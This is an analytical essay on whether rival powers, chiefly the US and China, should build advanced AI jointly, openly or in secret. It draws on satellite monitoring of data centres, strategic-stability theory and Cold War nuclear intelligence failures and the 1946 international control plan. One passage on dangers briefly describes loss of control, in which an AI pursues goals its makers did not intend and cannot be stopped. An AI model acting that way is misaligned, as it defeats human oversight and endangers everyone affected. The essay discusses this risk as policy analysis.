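# Joint AI Development or Secret Parallel Programmes: Effects on Stability Between Rival Powers

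## Joint, open and secret programmes, and what stability means

The United States and China, which regard each other as rivals, are the two states best placed to build the most powerful artificial intelligence. Leading AI companies openly aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most mental tasks. Superintelligence (ASI) would far exceed people at those tasks. Some strategists expect ASI to give its first owner a military lead so large that the other side could no longer defend itself or deter attack. If they are right, or if governments believe them, how the two states build AI could affect whether they stay at peace.

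Writers on the subject tend to present two options. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes one camp that wants an American-led effort modelled on the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, and another that wants international cooperation that includes China. Some in the second camp would go as far as a single worldwide project or a ban. Reducing these positions to a choice between joint and secret development leaves out a good deal.

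### Four arrangements and the ground between them

In joint development, rivals build AI in one shared project, or share results so that neither falls behind. Open parallel programmes are separate national efforts whose scale and progress each rival can observe. In secret parallel programmes, a state hides the existence, scale or progress of its work from its rival. Under a mutual halt, neither side builds the most advanced systems. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes such a halt as a global moratorium that would last until researchers have good reason to think they can resume without catastrophe, and says this might take decades.

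"National" is a loose word here, because a government can have an AI programme that it neither runs nor fully understands. Private firms own most of the American effort, while the Chinese effort is under more central control, as Karl Mueller notes in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues.

Most practical policies fall between the four. Mueller lists several that Washington and Beijing could adopt while still competing, including technology exchange between American and Chinese firms, rules that let each side see what the other is doing, and even deliberately leaving data centres exposed to attack as a sign of good faith. Barnett and Scher propose an "Off Switch", the technical and legal means to stop AI development on demand. States could build it before agreeing to use it, or without ever agreeing. Nuclear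 arms control also offers a precedent for openness without sharing technology. In 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union kept their separate arsenals but agreed to tell each other, at the start of each year, how many strategic weapons they planned to have by the end of that year.

### What a satellite can see

Whether a programme counts as open or secret depends on what outsiders can find out about it, and that varies greatly between parts of an AI project. A frontier project needs compute, the computing power used to train and run AI, which requires specialised chips, data centres to house them and electricity to run them. It also needs researchers to devise algorithms, the methods for turning compute and data into a capable system. Training produces the model weights, the numbers that make up the finished model, so anyone who copies the weights has the model.

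The power demand is hard to hide at scale. One H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, draws 700 watts, roughly what an average American home uses, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the demand of 100,000 H100s and their servers at about 130 megawatts. Nearly all of that power becomes heat, which has to leave the building.

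In its *Methodology*, the research organisation Epoch AI identifies AI data centres by three features that together distinguish them from warehouses and factories: cooling units around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. Its analysts use the number and size of the cooling fans to estimate how much heat a site can shed, then how much power it uses, and then the likely number of chips. At one Google building in Omaha, they found seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit document gave almost exactly the same figure. The method can fail if the analysts misidentify the equipment. When they mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, they calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size.

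Satellite images are most useful for monitoring a data centre during construction. In April 2025 the firm Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. An image taken less than three weeks earlier showed unfinished foundations, and the steel seems to have neared completion only around August. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, which describes this case, also notes that the outside of a site changes little once it is running. Cars in the car park then show little more than that staff have come to work.

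Small sites are also hard to detect by satellite. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, put the floor for reliable detection at about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100 chips. A state that wanted to hide something larger might do best to use an ordinary industrial building, which *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) rates as easier to arrange than a site under the sea or in a mine. Epoch AI estimated on 3 December 2026 that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI compute, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 per cent, and most of the sites in it are American. Intelligence services can presumably locate more, because they have their own satellites, sensors and intercepts, which arms-control diplomats call national technical means.

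None of these instruments can show what happens inside a building. Satellite images do not reveal which chips a data centre holds, who is renting them or what they are computing. Nor can they detect algorithms, model weights or a research team's discovery of a way to do the same work with a tenth of the compute. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, an article in AI Frontiers, makes this a central objection to any scheme that relies on rivals watching each other, because chips and data centres are probably a poor guide to how far a rival has got. A programme's scale can therefore be visible while its progress stays secret. Inspectors inside the building could narrow that gap, but what they learn while confirming that a state is keeping its word may also expose secrets that endanger it, a problem known as the transparency–security trade-off.

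### Strategic stability

The usual standard for comparing such arrangements is strategic stability, a concept from nuclear strategy that experts have used for decades without agreeing on what it means. Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, reports three senses distinguished by Edward Warner, an American representative at the New START arms talks. In the broadest sense, strategic stability means that states live in harmony. In a narrower sense, it means that nuclear-armed states are not fighting each other. In the narrowest sense, it means that neither side has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first (crisis stability) or to build up its forces (arms-race stability).

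The narrow sense is the useful one for AI, because two states can be bitter rivals and still be stable in this way. It is also close to the one document in which two nuclear powers formally set out what they meant by stability, the *Soviet-United States Joint Statement* of 1 June 1990, in the George H.W. Bush Library. The two governments agreed to seek agreements that would "remove incentives for a nuclear first strike", to give priority to weapons able to survive such a strike, and to reduce the concentration of warheads on missiles and bombers. (A missile with ten warheads is a tempting target, since an enemy can destroy all ten with one or two of its own.) They named transparency and predictability as aims alongside stability, and listed "unexpected technological breakthrough" among the things that might set off a nuclear war. The terms crisis stability and arms-race stability do not appear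 in the statement. They come from arms-control theory, and Acton recounts that Thomas Schelling had set out the idea of crisis stability at length in 1960. *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025) judges that the two-part definition is close to what the two governments agreed.

Acton argues that the two parts are the same phenomenon on different timescales. A state that fears a first strike can fire within minutes, put its forces on alert within hours, move existing weapons within months, or build new ones over years. His best example is Nikita Khrushchev, who learned in early 1962 that the Americans had examined a plan for a first strike during the Berlin crisis the summer before. The news helped persuade him to send missiles to Cuba. For AI, the slow response is to race to train stronger systems, and the fast one is to attack a rival who seems about to finish.

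Katzke and Futerman think the nuclear concept of stability carries over to AI. ASI might find and disable the submarines and mobile missiles that a state relies on for retaliation, and a rival's project would then threaten the survivability that the 1990 statement was meant to protect. James Fearon, in Kreps and colleagues, doubts that any AI could do this reliably, because nobody could test such an attack in the real world beforehand and the defender could respond with decoys, random movements and computers cut off from every network. Fearon's technical argument looks strong, but it does not rule out instability, because leaders act on what they expect, and Mueller points out that fear of a disarming strike could be enough to prompt a state to attack.

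The classic theory of strategic stability also faced a political difficulty on the Chinese side. When Acton wrote, much of the Chinese literature held that stability requires balance and symmetry, so the theory could not apply directly to two powers as unequal as China and the United States. Chinese strategists have since worked with a notion of "asymmetric" stability, which Katzke and Futerman describe as resting on mutual vulnerability.

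### The security dilemma and preventive attack

Relations between two states can become unstable even when neither wants them to. The standard account comes from the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that much of what a state does to make itself safer leaves other states less safe. Before the First World War, for example, Britain needed a navy to keep its sea lanes open, but any navy large enough for that could also cut off German trade, whatever the British intended. Germany built ships of its own, which Britain took as proof of hostility.

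Jervis quotes a memorandum in which a British officer weighed, in 1903, whether to build a railway towards Seistan, on the border of Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. The officer recommended building because Britain would be much worse off if only Russia built, although if both built, Britain would have spent a good deal of money and be no better off. He did not consider the case in which neither side built, and Jervis remarks that this omission strongly biased the analysis. An argument about AI that compares winning the race only with losing it also leaves out the case in which neither side races.

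Jervis argues that the severity of the dilemma depends on two things. The first is whether attack has the advantage over defence. If a dollar spent on attack buys more than a dollar spent on defence, states race; if the side that strikes first does better, they are tempted to strike in a crisis. Stability in arms races and stability in crises therefore have separate causes, and a measure that improves one may not improve the other. The second is whether a rival can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also contributed to Kreps and colleagues, think this is difficult with AI because an algorithm that schedules a supply chain can also coordinate a swarm of drones. Katzke and Futerman reply that a project to build ASI would be distinguishable from ordinary civilian AI. Both claims may be right, since a rival could perhaps recognise a giant training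 project without knowing what the result was for.

Jervis adds that inspection can ease the dilemma when each side would cooperate if it expected the other to do the same. Katzke and Futerman call a race with these incentives a trust dilemma. But even perfect inspection cannot guarantee that a peaceful rival will stay peaceful.

If inspection fails or never begins, a state that sees itself falling behind may consider force. A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from gaining a future advantage, because the attacker would rather fight now than later on worse terms. A pre-emptive attack is a response to an attack that the state believes is about to happen. Mueller notes that pre-emptive war may be legal, while merely preventive war usually is not. Writers on AI often blur the two. Katzke and Futerman call a strike on American data centres "preemptive", although it would be preventive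 because the feared system would not yet exist. Besides bombing, an attacker might use a cyberattack, sabotage a chip factory or power station, or assassinate researchers, and some of these acts would be hard to trace. The state that is behind might not want to attack at all. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the Americans go first and then copy them.

### The dangers, and the price of sharing

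The first danger to judge these arrangements by is war between the rivals, which could start with a preventive attack or a crisis that neither side can back out of.

The second is that haste leads developers to cut corners on safety. Miles Brundage, in Kreps and colleagues, already sees this among companies and expects the consequences to grow as the systems become more powerful. The most extreme outcome is loss of control, in which an AI pursues goals its makers did not intend and they cannot stop it. Katzke and Futerman observe that ASI would give a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, since otherwise rivals would catch up, and that control is most likely to fail during such rapid growth.

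The third is domination by whoever controls the resulting system. One state could dominate the rest of the world. A small group could also dominate its own country, because a system able to overpower a foreign army would also give its controllers enormous power at home.

An arrangement can do well on one of these and badly on another. Sarah Kreps, writing in the same volume as Brundage, argues that a faster, more transparent race might reduce the danger of war by shortening the period in which each side has to guess how far the other has got. Brundage regards the speed itself as the hazard. Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and favour a halt, rate the risk of war and loss of control under a halt as low, but the risk of locking in a bad political order as middling. They rate all three risks as high for an American national project, but rate its risk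 of misuse by terrorists and other outsiders as low, since fewer people can get hold of the technology when it is kept in a single guarded project.

That last rating points to the main risk of sharing, which is that the technology will be stolen or spread to others. Every additional partner, laboratory or inspector is another route by which weights or algorithms can leak, and nobody can recall a copied file. Mueller writes that sharing technology may reduce a rival's suspicion but also tends to increase the rival's capacity to attack. Outsiders may pose a greater danger than the partner. Fearon notes that if AGI let individuals anywhere design and release a deadly pathogen, more than one of the world's eight billion people would try.

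## How secrecy misled rivals, 1939 to 1961

Secrecy slows the spread of a technology, but it also leaves rivals guessing how far the work has progressed. Between 1939 and 1961, American officials feared a German atomic bomb that Germany was not seriously trying to build, expected the Soviet bomb nearly four years later than it came, and then prepared for hundreds of Soviet bombers and missiles that did not exist.

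### The German bomb

The American and British bomb projects began as a defence against Germany. The émigré physicists who pressed for them, including Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard in America and Rudolf Peierls and Otto Frisch in Britain, feared that their former colleagues would build a bomb first. This fear peaked among American scientists in mid-1942, according to *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (Wellerstein, 2015), largely because they had just convinced themselves that a bomb was feasible and assumed that the Germans had reached the same conclusion, perhaps sooner. Arthur Compton, who headed the project's Chicago laboratory, warned in June 1942 that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they "should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943", a year before the first American bombs were due. Compton had no access to intelligence on German work, and his warning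 supported the larger programme he wanted.

The Germans did know roughly what the Americans knew. At about the time Compton wrote, they decided that a bomb would take an immense effort beyond their resources, and that nobody else was likely to succeed either. Each side judged the other by its own view of the problem. The secrecy of the American programme, the Manhattan Project, probably helped to keep Germany from trying to build a bomb, since the Germans saw nothing to make them reconsider.

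By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that Germany was making no real progress towards a bomb. The British had a spy in Germany, the chemist Paul Rosbaud, and they saw no sign of the factories a bomb would need. They could also follow the movements of Werner Heisenberg, the leading German physicist, too easily for someone doing secret weapons work. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, agreed in January 1944 that a German atomic weapon was unlikely. But he wrote that while any definite possibility remained, "we cannot afford to accept it as a final conclusion". Spies could hardly prove that no such possibility existed.

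The proof came from the Alsos mission, a team of scientists and intelligence officers who followed the Allied armies and seized German papers, equipment and physicists. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes the mission's scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, who recalled that documents found at Strasbourg in November 1944 were "irrefutable" evidence that Germany had no atomic weapons and lagged far behind even in reactor research. Colonel Boris Pash, who commanded the mission, reported that the Germans had not got as far as the Americans had early in 1941. The Concord Review's *a german bomb* (2023), quoting Rick Atkinson's history of the war, adds that German scientists had to file a "certificate of urgency" to buy two slide rules. The belief that Germany nearly built a bomb has persisted nonetheless. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's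 Bomb*, describes Heisenberg as on the verge of building one when the Americans captured him, which is hard to reconcile with what Alsos found.

The American work continued, partly because Groves was not fully convinced until the spring of 1945 and partly because its purpose had changed. Vannevar Bush, who oversaw American wartime research, discussed the bomb's possible use against Japan with President Roosevelt in June 1943. In February 1944 Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, told members of Congress that the country was probably in a race with the enemy. By June he was describing that race in the past tense to justify what the project had already spent. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, was the only scientist to leave the Los Alamos laboratory once it was clear that Germany was not competing. Wellerstein observes that the uncertainty suited Groves, because the prospect of a German bomb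 was so unacceptable that it could justify nearly anything.

### The Soviet bomb

American intelligence analysts then made the opposite error and underestimated a rival's progress. In October 1946, while governments were debating a plan to put atomic energy under joint ownership, they expected the first Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 the CIA considered mid-1950 the earliest possible date and mid-1953 the most probable. Its analysts repeated that forecast on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet Union tested a bomb. Steury notes that the forecast had become more precise but less accurate over three years of analysis.

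Soviet security had left the analysts with few direct sources. In March 1948 the CIA's field officers complained that no useful scientific information was coming out of the Soviet Union. The analysts therefore reasoned from what a bomb programme would need, much as outsiders might now judge Chinese AI by its supply of chips. The United States had a near-monopoly of ore containing 50 per cent uranium or more, while Soviet ore often held 1 or 2 per cent. Britain and America had gained control of foreign sources of ore, and export restrictions covered the equipment for processing it. Working from pre-war geological surveys, the analysts concluded that the Soviet Union was short of uranium, and they assumed that its scientists could go no faster than the Americans had. The surveys did not show the deposits that the Soviets were already mining in the Urals.

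The CIA had better evidence of the size of the Soviet nuclear programme. In December 1946 a chemical engineer at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that his plant was making very pure calcium, which chemists can use to separate uranium metal from its ore. Within weeks he was reporting shipments of 30 tons a month to the Soviet Union, enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The United States then produced only 3 to 5 tons of such calcium a year. CIA analysts concluded in June 1947 that the shipments pointed to two large plutonium reactors, but set the finding aside because they estimated that Soviet uranium reserves were too small for a project of that size.

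They also discounted espionage. Soviet spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project so thoroughly that the first Soviet device may have been very similar to the bomb dropped on Nagasaki, according to Lobner, in *CIA's 1950 Nuclear Security Assessments After the Soviet's First Nuclear Test*. Yet as late as July 1950 the CIA held that Moscow had gained nothing from this espionage. A government that keeps a programme secret can overrate its lead because it may not know what has leaked. The Soviets also had help from captured German scientists, from what the Americans published after the war, and from knowing that a bomb would work.

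Stalin wanted to keep the test secret as well. *JOE-1* (2009), named after the American label for the explosion, explains that he did not want to give Washington a reason to speed up its own weapons work. His government did not know that the Americans had a system for detecting nuclear tests, so President Truman's public announcement probably stunned it. According to the National Security Archive, the system had been running routinely only since that spring.

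After this surprise, American estimates of the Soviet arsenal were too high. In August 1950, CIA analysts estimated that the Soviet Union had 25 bombs it could use against the United States. The country had no stockpile of ready weapons that year, according to Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*. NSC 68, the 1950 paper that set out American strategy for the Cold War, projected 200 Soviet bombs by mid-1954 and identified that year as the time of greatest danger.

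### Bombers, missiles and a bluff

In 1955, at an air display over Moscow, Soviet pilots flew what seem to have been the same ten Bison heavy bombers past the reviewing stand in different formations. Western observers thought they had seen at least 20. The CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* explains that they inferred a total of up to 40 because some aircraft are always under repair. The Soviet Union probably had only those ten. Over the next two years, American analysts projected a force of 700 to 800 heavy bombers. Garthoff gives the real peak as 150, plus 50 configured as tankers. In the foreword to the March 1956 estimate, the analysts admitted that current evidence was "incomplete and sometimes even fragmentary" and that they were relying partly on their own judgement of what Soviet leaders would think they needed.

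This supposed "bomber gap" strengthened calls for faster American bomber production, which sped up sharply after the display, according to Arms Control Wonk (2012). Two kinds of evidence disproved the gap. In July 1956 the U-2, a spy plane that flew too high for Soviet fighters, photographed nine bomber bases, and the pictures showed no Bisons. CIA economists also studied the aircraft factories and concluded that they could not be producing bombers anywhere near the projected rate.

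By then the Soviet Union had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, both in 1957. Many American analysts assumed that Moscow had switched from bombers to missiles. In a forum transcribed in the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, the journalist Fred Kaplan pointed out that they kept predicting the same number, 500, but now of missiles instead of bombers. The fear was that a surprise attack with that many missiles could destroy American bombers on the ground and leave the United States unable to retaliate.

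The forecasts of Soviet ICBM launchers below come from declassified estimates. Garthoff gives the figure from 1957. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975) gives most of the others and the later count of actual Soviet launchers. The August 1960 forecasts for mid-1961 are from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), and the last row is from the *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961).

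| Date of estimate | Main forecast, mid-1961 (actual: 4) | Air Force forecast, mid-1961 | Main forecast, mid-1963 (actual: 91) | Air Force forecast, mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | up to 500 | – | – | – |
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | 350–450 | 640 |
| August 1960 | 150 | 200 | 400 | 700 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | at least 120 | 150–300 | 550 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 (in September) | about 50 | 75–125 | about 250 |

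In August 1960 the Army and Navy expected only 50 Soviet launchers by mid-1961, a quarter of the Air Force figure, and the agencies attached 36 dissenting footnotes to the estimate. Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, find it unsurprising that the worst exaggerations came from the Air Force, which stood to gain most from a large Soviet threat. But nobody had the evidence to settle the argument. By April 1960 analysts had examined about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only one, the test range at Tyuratam. Roland Inlow, a CIA analyst, calculated that a force of 500 missiles could require up to 500,000 construction workers, and he found no trace of such an effort. The Air Force replied that American intelligence was missing it. This was hard to refute because U-2 pilots had not covered the whole country, and on 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot down the U-2 on its way to photograph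 two of the suspected sites.

Khrushchev encouraged the mistake. In February 1959 he announced that his country had "organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles", and by June the CIA's missile analysts were accepting this as fact. The first Soviet ICBM was bulky and used fuel that could not stay in the missile for long, so the Soviets deployed only a handful and waited for a better model. Timothy Naftali, a historian who spoke at the same forum as Kaplan, described Politburo records in which the leaders worry about collapsing balconies on blocks of flats. Late in 1959 Khrushchev decided to cut his conventional forces, spend more on consumers, and put his military investment into missiles that would take years to arrive. He bluffed because he feared that the Americans would exploit the delay. An American officer who spied for him, William Whalen, had access to the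 American estimates, so Khrushchev could probably tell that the bluff was working.

Satellite photographs largely settled the argument over the missile gap. The first successful Corona spy satellite, in August 1960, brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel working for the CIA and the British, told them that the missile gap was a hoax. That September the US intelligence agencies reported "a sharp downward revision" in their estimate of Soviet missile strength, although they said they had good coverage of only somewhat more than half of the likely deployment areas. The Air Force still dissented, partly because it thought such an aggressive Soviet foreign policy must have a substantial missile force behind it, which was the conclusion Khrushchev had wanted Americans to draw.

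The United States started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes after Sputnik. It also sent 60 Thor missiles to Britain, 30 Jupiters to Italy and 15 to Turkey, a deployment that *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* attributes partly to the missile gap. Bird and Bird conclude that a real gap existed in America's favour by 1961, and probably as early as 1959.

### Insurance against the worst case

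Garthoff, who had worked on such estimates, explains that they tended to run high because analysts believed an underestimate could bring defeat, while an overestimate would only mean buying more defence than the country needed.

A simple calculation shows how this reasoning leads to larger forces when secrecy increases uncertainty. Suppose a planner thinks that each missile too few does nine times as much harm as each missile too many. To minimise the expected harm, the planner should prepare for a number of missiles that the rival has only a one-in-ten chance of exceeding. If the rival has somewhere between 80 and 120 missiles, with every number equally likely, that number is 116. If secrecy widens the range to between 0 and 200, it rises to 180, although the average estimate is still 100. The rival sees the larger force but not the uncertainty behind it, and may respond by building up its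 own.

Garthoff thinks American analysts treated Soviet forces as a fixed fact to discover and rarely considered that Moscow might be reacting to what the United States built, including what it built because of the analysts' own estimates.

Worst-case reasoning cannot explain every error. The same analysts who overestimated the Soviet ICBM force underestimated the shorter-range missiles aimed at Europe and Asia. In 1960 they expected the Soviets to stop at 250 launchers for these missiles, but the number eventually reached 709. Americans worried most about weapons that could reach America, and they assumed that Soviet planners had the same priorities. Secrecy allowed fear, habit and the interests of the armed services to influence these estimates.

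There is less evidence about how the American build-up looked from Moscow. Garthoff reports that Soviet intelligence seems to have considerably exaggerated Western belligerence, and Naftali says Russian records show that Soviet leaders feared an American attack and were not seeking the ability to strike first. A Soviet recollection in American Heritage's *cold war through looking glass* recounts that people took General Eisenhower's election in 1952 to mean that America had decided to fight, and that an army of 100,000 men lived in tents on the Siberian tundra, ready for an invasion from Alaska. The fear was therefore older than the missile gap, and the build-up can at most have reinforced it.

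An accurate count of Soviet missiles did not stop the American build-up either. Robert McNamara, who became Secretary of Defense in 1961, acknowledged in 1967 that the Soviet Union had only a small stock of long-range missiles when he took office. Weapons and Warfare reports his explanation that the United States had produced Minuteman and Polaris missiles to be safe, because the Soviet Union had the industry to build many more missiles and Washington was unsure of its intentions. Satellite photographs of existing launchers could not show whether the Soviet Union would later decide to build more.

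### When openness exposes weakness

If secrecy caused such errors, openness should have reduced the danger. In July 1955 Eisenhower proposed Open Skies, under which the United States and the Soviet Union would each let the other photograph its territory from the air. The Cold War Museum records that the Soviet Union rejected the proposal. The usual explanation is that Soviet leaders had weakness to hide, which is plausible given the true size of their bomber force. Direct evidence of their reasons is weaker. The closest is a passage about missiles in Khrushchev's memoirs, which TIME published. He recalls worrying that an enemy could easily spot the launch pad of his first ICBM from a plane or satellite and destroy the missile before launch. His solution was to hide missiles in covered shafts.

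The worry was justified, because American analysts who studied the new Soviet missile base at Yur'ya in September 1961 noted that it had no protection against blast and was "highly vulnerable to attack". The photographs reassured Washington about the number of missiles, but also showed where to aim. Inspection can therefore increase the risk of a disarming strike against a weak state, and a stronger rival's promise that it only wants to look may not reassure it.

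Satellites revealed much of what the Soviet Union had refused to disclose, which calmed fears in Washington. Four days after the September 1961 estimate, the columnist Joseph Alsop, who had done much to spread the idea of a missile gap, reported that the Soviets had too few missiles to consider a surprise attack. Bird and Bird add that the finding exposed Khrushchev's bluff just as the Berlin crisis was nearing its peak. In October, McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, refuted the idea of a missile gap in a widely publicised speech.

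Some historians think that this exposure helped cause the Cuban missile crisis a year later. Khrushchev could no longer bluff with ICBMs he did not have, but American analysts credited him with 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, which could reach American cities from Cuba. Garthoff traces the crisis to Soviet strategic weakness. JFK: The Last Speech, a history site, links the Cuban missiles to a deliberate, high-risk policy that Khrushchev announced to the Soviet leadership in January 1962, three months after Gilpatric spoke. After the crisis, American analysts reached a compatible view in the *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* (1963), judging that the Soviets were far from willing to accept inferiority and would try to offset it by means other than matching American numbers.

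Other accounts emphasise different reasons for Khrushchev's decision. Colhoun, in *The Untold Origins of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, argues that American moves against Cuba were a major factor, since Khrushchev was receiving reports of Operation Mongoose, the covert campaign against Fidel Castro's government. Air & Space Forces Magazine stresses his belief that Kennedy was weak, which he formed after the failed Bay of Pigs invasion and their 1961 meeting in Vienna. Acton thinks the news that American officials had examined a first strike during the Berlin crisis also helped to persuade him.

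These explanations are compatible. A wish to protect Castro would explain the choice of Cuba, and a low opinion of Kennedy would explain why Khrushchev expected to get away with it. The strategic balance seems to explain better than either why he sent nuclear missiles that could reach the United States. The case that publicity tipped the decision is weaker, because it rests mostly on timing. Khrushchev had known for years how few missiles he had, and the American missiles in Turkey would have troubled him even if Gilpatric had not spoken.

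## The 1946 plan to put atomic energy under joint ownership

Rival powers probably came closest to jointly developing a decisive weapon in 1946, when the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a plan under which neither would have had its own bomb programme. An international authority would have owned the world's uranium and run every plant able to make material for a bomb.

### Bohr's appeal

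Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943 and learned of the bomb project in England. *Open Letter to the United Nations* (Bohr, 1950) quotes the memorandum he wrote for President Roosevelt in July 1944, in which he argued that any temporary advantage from the bomb might matter less than the lasting danger once other countries had it too. To prevent a secret arms race, states would have to open their industry, and even their military preparations, to one another. He thought they would agree only in return for a guarantee of common security, and that the leading country should propose this while the wartime alliance lasted. In March 1945 he added that if it waited until others had their own programmes, the proposal might look like "an attempt at coercion".

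The first talks Bohr proposed to Roosevelt could take place without giving Moscow the design of the bomb. The governments needed only to discuss what each would do if the possibilities opened up by physics, already known in outline, became real. Bohr expected to learn something from these talks, because no government could judge the others' sincerity until they discussed what each would concede.

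Roosevelt and Churchill turned Bohr down on 19 September 1944. In *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (Atomic Archive, 1944), named after the British code word for the project, they rejected the idea of telling the world about the bomb and insisted on "the utmost secrecy". They also ordered enquiries to make sure that Bohr leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians". They gave no other reason, but they also agreed that Britain and America would go on working together after Japan's defeat, so they presumably hoped to keep their joint lead. Soviet spies were already inside the project, so an early approach would have told Stalin little that he could not find out anyway, and he could see from his allies' silence that they were hiding something.

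### Why the consultants gave up on inspection

After Hiroshima, the US government took up part of Bohr's idea. In January 1946 the United Nations created an Atomic Energy Commission, and Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, headed a committee to prepare the American position. Its five consultants were David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority; J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory; and three company executives. Their work, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

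The consultants first considered the obvious scheme, in which states would promise not to build bombs, keep their own atomic plants and admit inspectors, and concluded unanimously that it would not work. Making fuel for a power station and making material for a bomb involve much the same steps, so inspectors would have to judge what a plant's owners intended. One large plant for separating uranium might need 300 inspectors, with the right to question people of any rank. Inspectors would also have to keep track of where scientists worked, and probably of students too. Few able engineers would want such a job. Inspectors who did no research would soon fall behind the people they were watching, and the consultants remarked that they could not look intelligently for a factory built on a principle they had never heard of.

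The Acheson-Lilienthal Report argued that the political difficulties of inspection were worse than the technical ones. Foreigners prying into mines and factories would cause resentment everywhere, including in America. A state that suspected others of cheating would also have a strong reason to begin secret work itself, so inspection could produce the violations it was meant to prevent.

### What the authority would own

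Uranium is the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction, so an agency that controlled all the uranium would control every route to a bomb. The consultants acknowledged that control would be vastly harder if clay or iron could be used instead.

They therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium. Thorium can be turned into bomb material once some uranium is available. The authority would run the mines, the refineries, the separation plants and the reactors that make plutonium, and it alone would do research on atomic explosives. Countries could operate research reactors and some power stations under licence, with fuel leased from the authority. This fuel would be "denatured", or mixed with a substance that made it useless for bombs. Removing that substance would take a complex plant and considerable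 skill. The authority's reactors would supply about half of all atomic power, and national reactors would supply the rest.

Joint ownership would make cheating much easier to recognise. If only the authority could lawfully mine uranium, any other uranium mine would be a violation, whatever its owner said it was for. Inspection would remain, but the authority would do much of it through its other work. Its geologists would survey deposits around the world, and its engineers would hear what their colleagues in each country were doing. If they suspected a hidden plant, the authority could ask an international court to request access.

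The plan also had to account for a state seizing the plants on its territory, which no United Nations guard could stop a great power from doing. Barnard and colleagues therefore proposed that the authority spread its plants and stockpiles among countries, so that if one state seized those within its borders, the others would have similar ones within theirs. A seizure would also warn the other powers. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for Congress, reports the consultants' estimate that the offender would need about a year to make enough bombs to be a serious threat. The other powers could use that year to arm themselves or go to war. In effect, the plan would have kept all the great powers at roughly the same known distance from a bomb. Lilienthal conceded that the plan was only a warning device, and he and Acheson argued that absolute security was impossible.

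### Baruch's terms and Gromyko's reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan. Baruch thought a warning was not enough. In his speech of 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he kept the authority but added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for states that made bombs, seized plants or obstructed the authority's work. The five permanent members of the Security Council would not be able to veto this punishment. He also warned that a state which had prepared in secret might need much less than 12 months to use a seized plant to make a bomb.

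The Acheson and Lilienthal groups unanimously opposed the sanctions as unworkable. Wu also points out that the United States had wanted a veto when the United Nations was founded, so that others could not send American forces into action without its consent. Baruch was asking the Soviet Union to accept a risk that the United States had refused. Removing the veto would probably have added little security, because the consultants already expected a serious violation to mean war, and no voting rule could make a great power submit to punishment without one.

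Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a draft treaty, which appears in a Soviet collection at the Marxists Internet Archive. States would ban the production and use of atomic weapons, destroy existing ones, which only the United States had, within three months of the treaty taking effect, and pass laws within six months to punish violators. The draft did not provide for inspection, which Gromyko left for a committee to study, and he insisted on keeping the veto. Walter Bedell Smith, the American ambassador in Moscow, called the proposal "thoroughly disingenuous" in a telegram and said that it obscured the basic issue of inspection (Smith, 1946, *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*).

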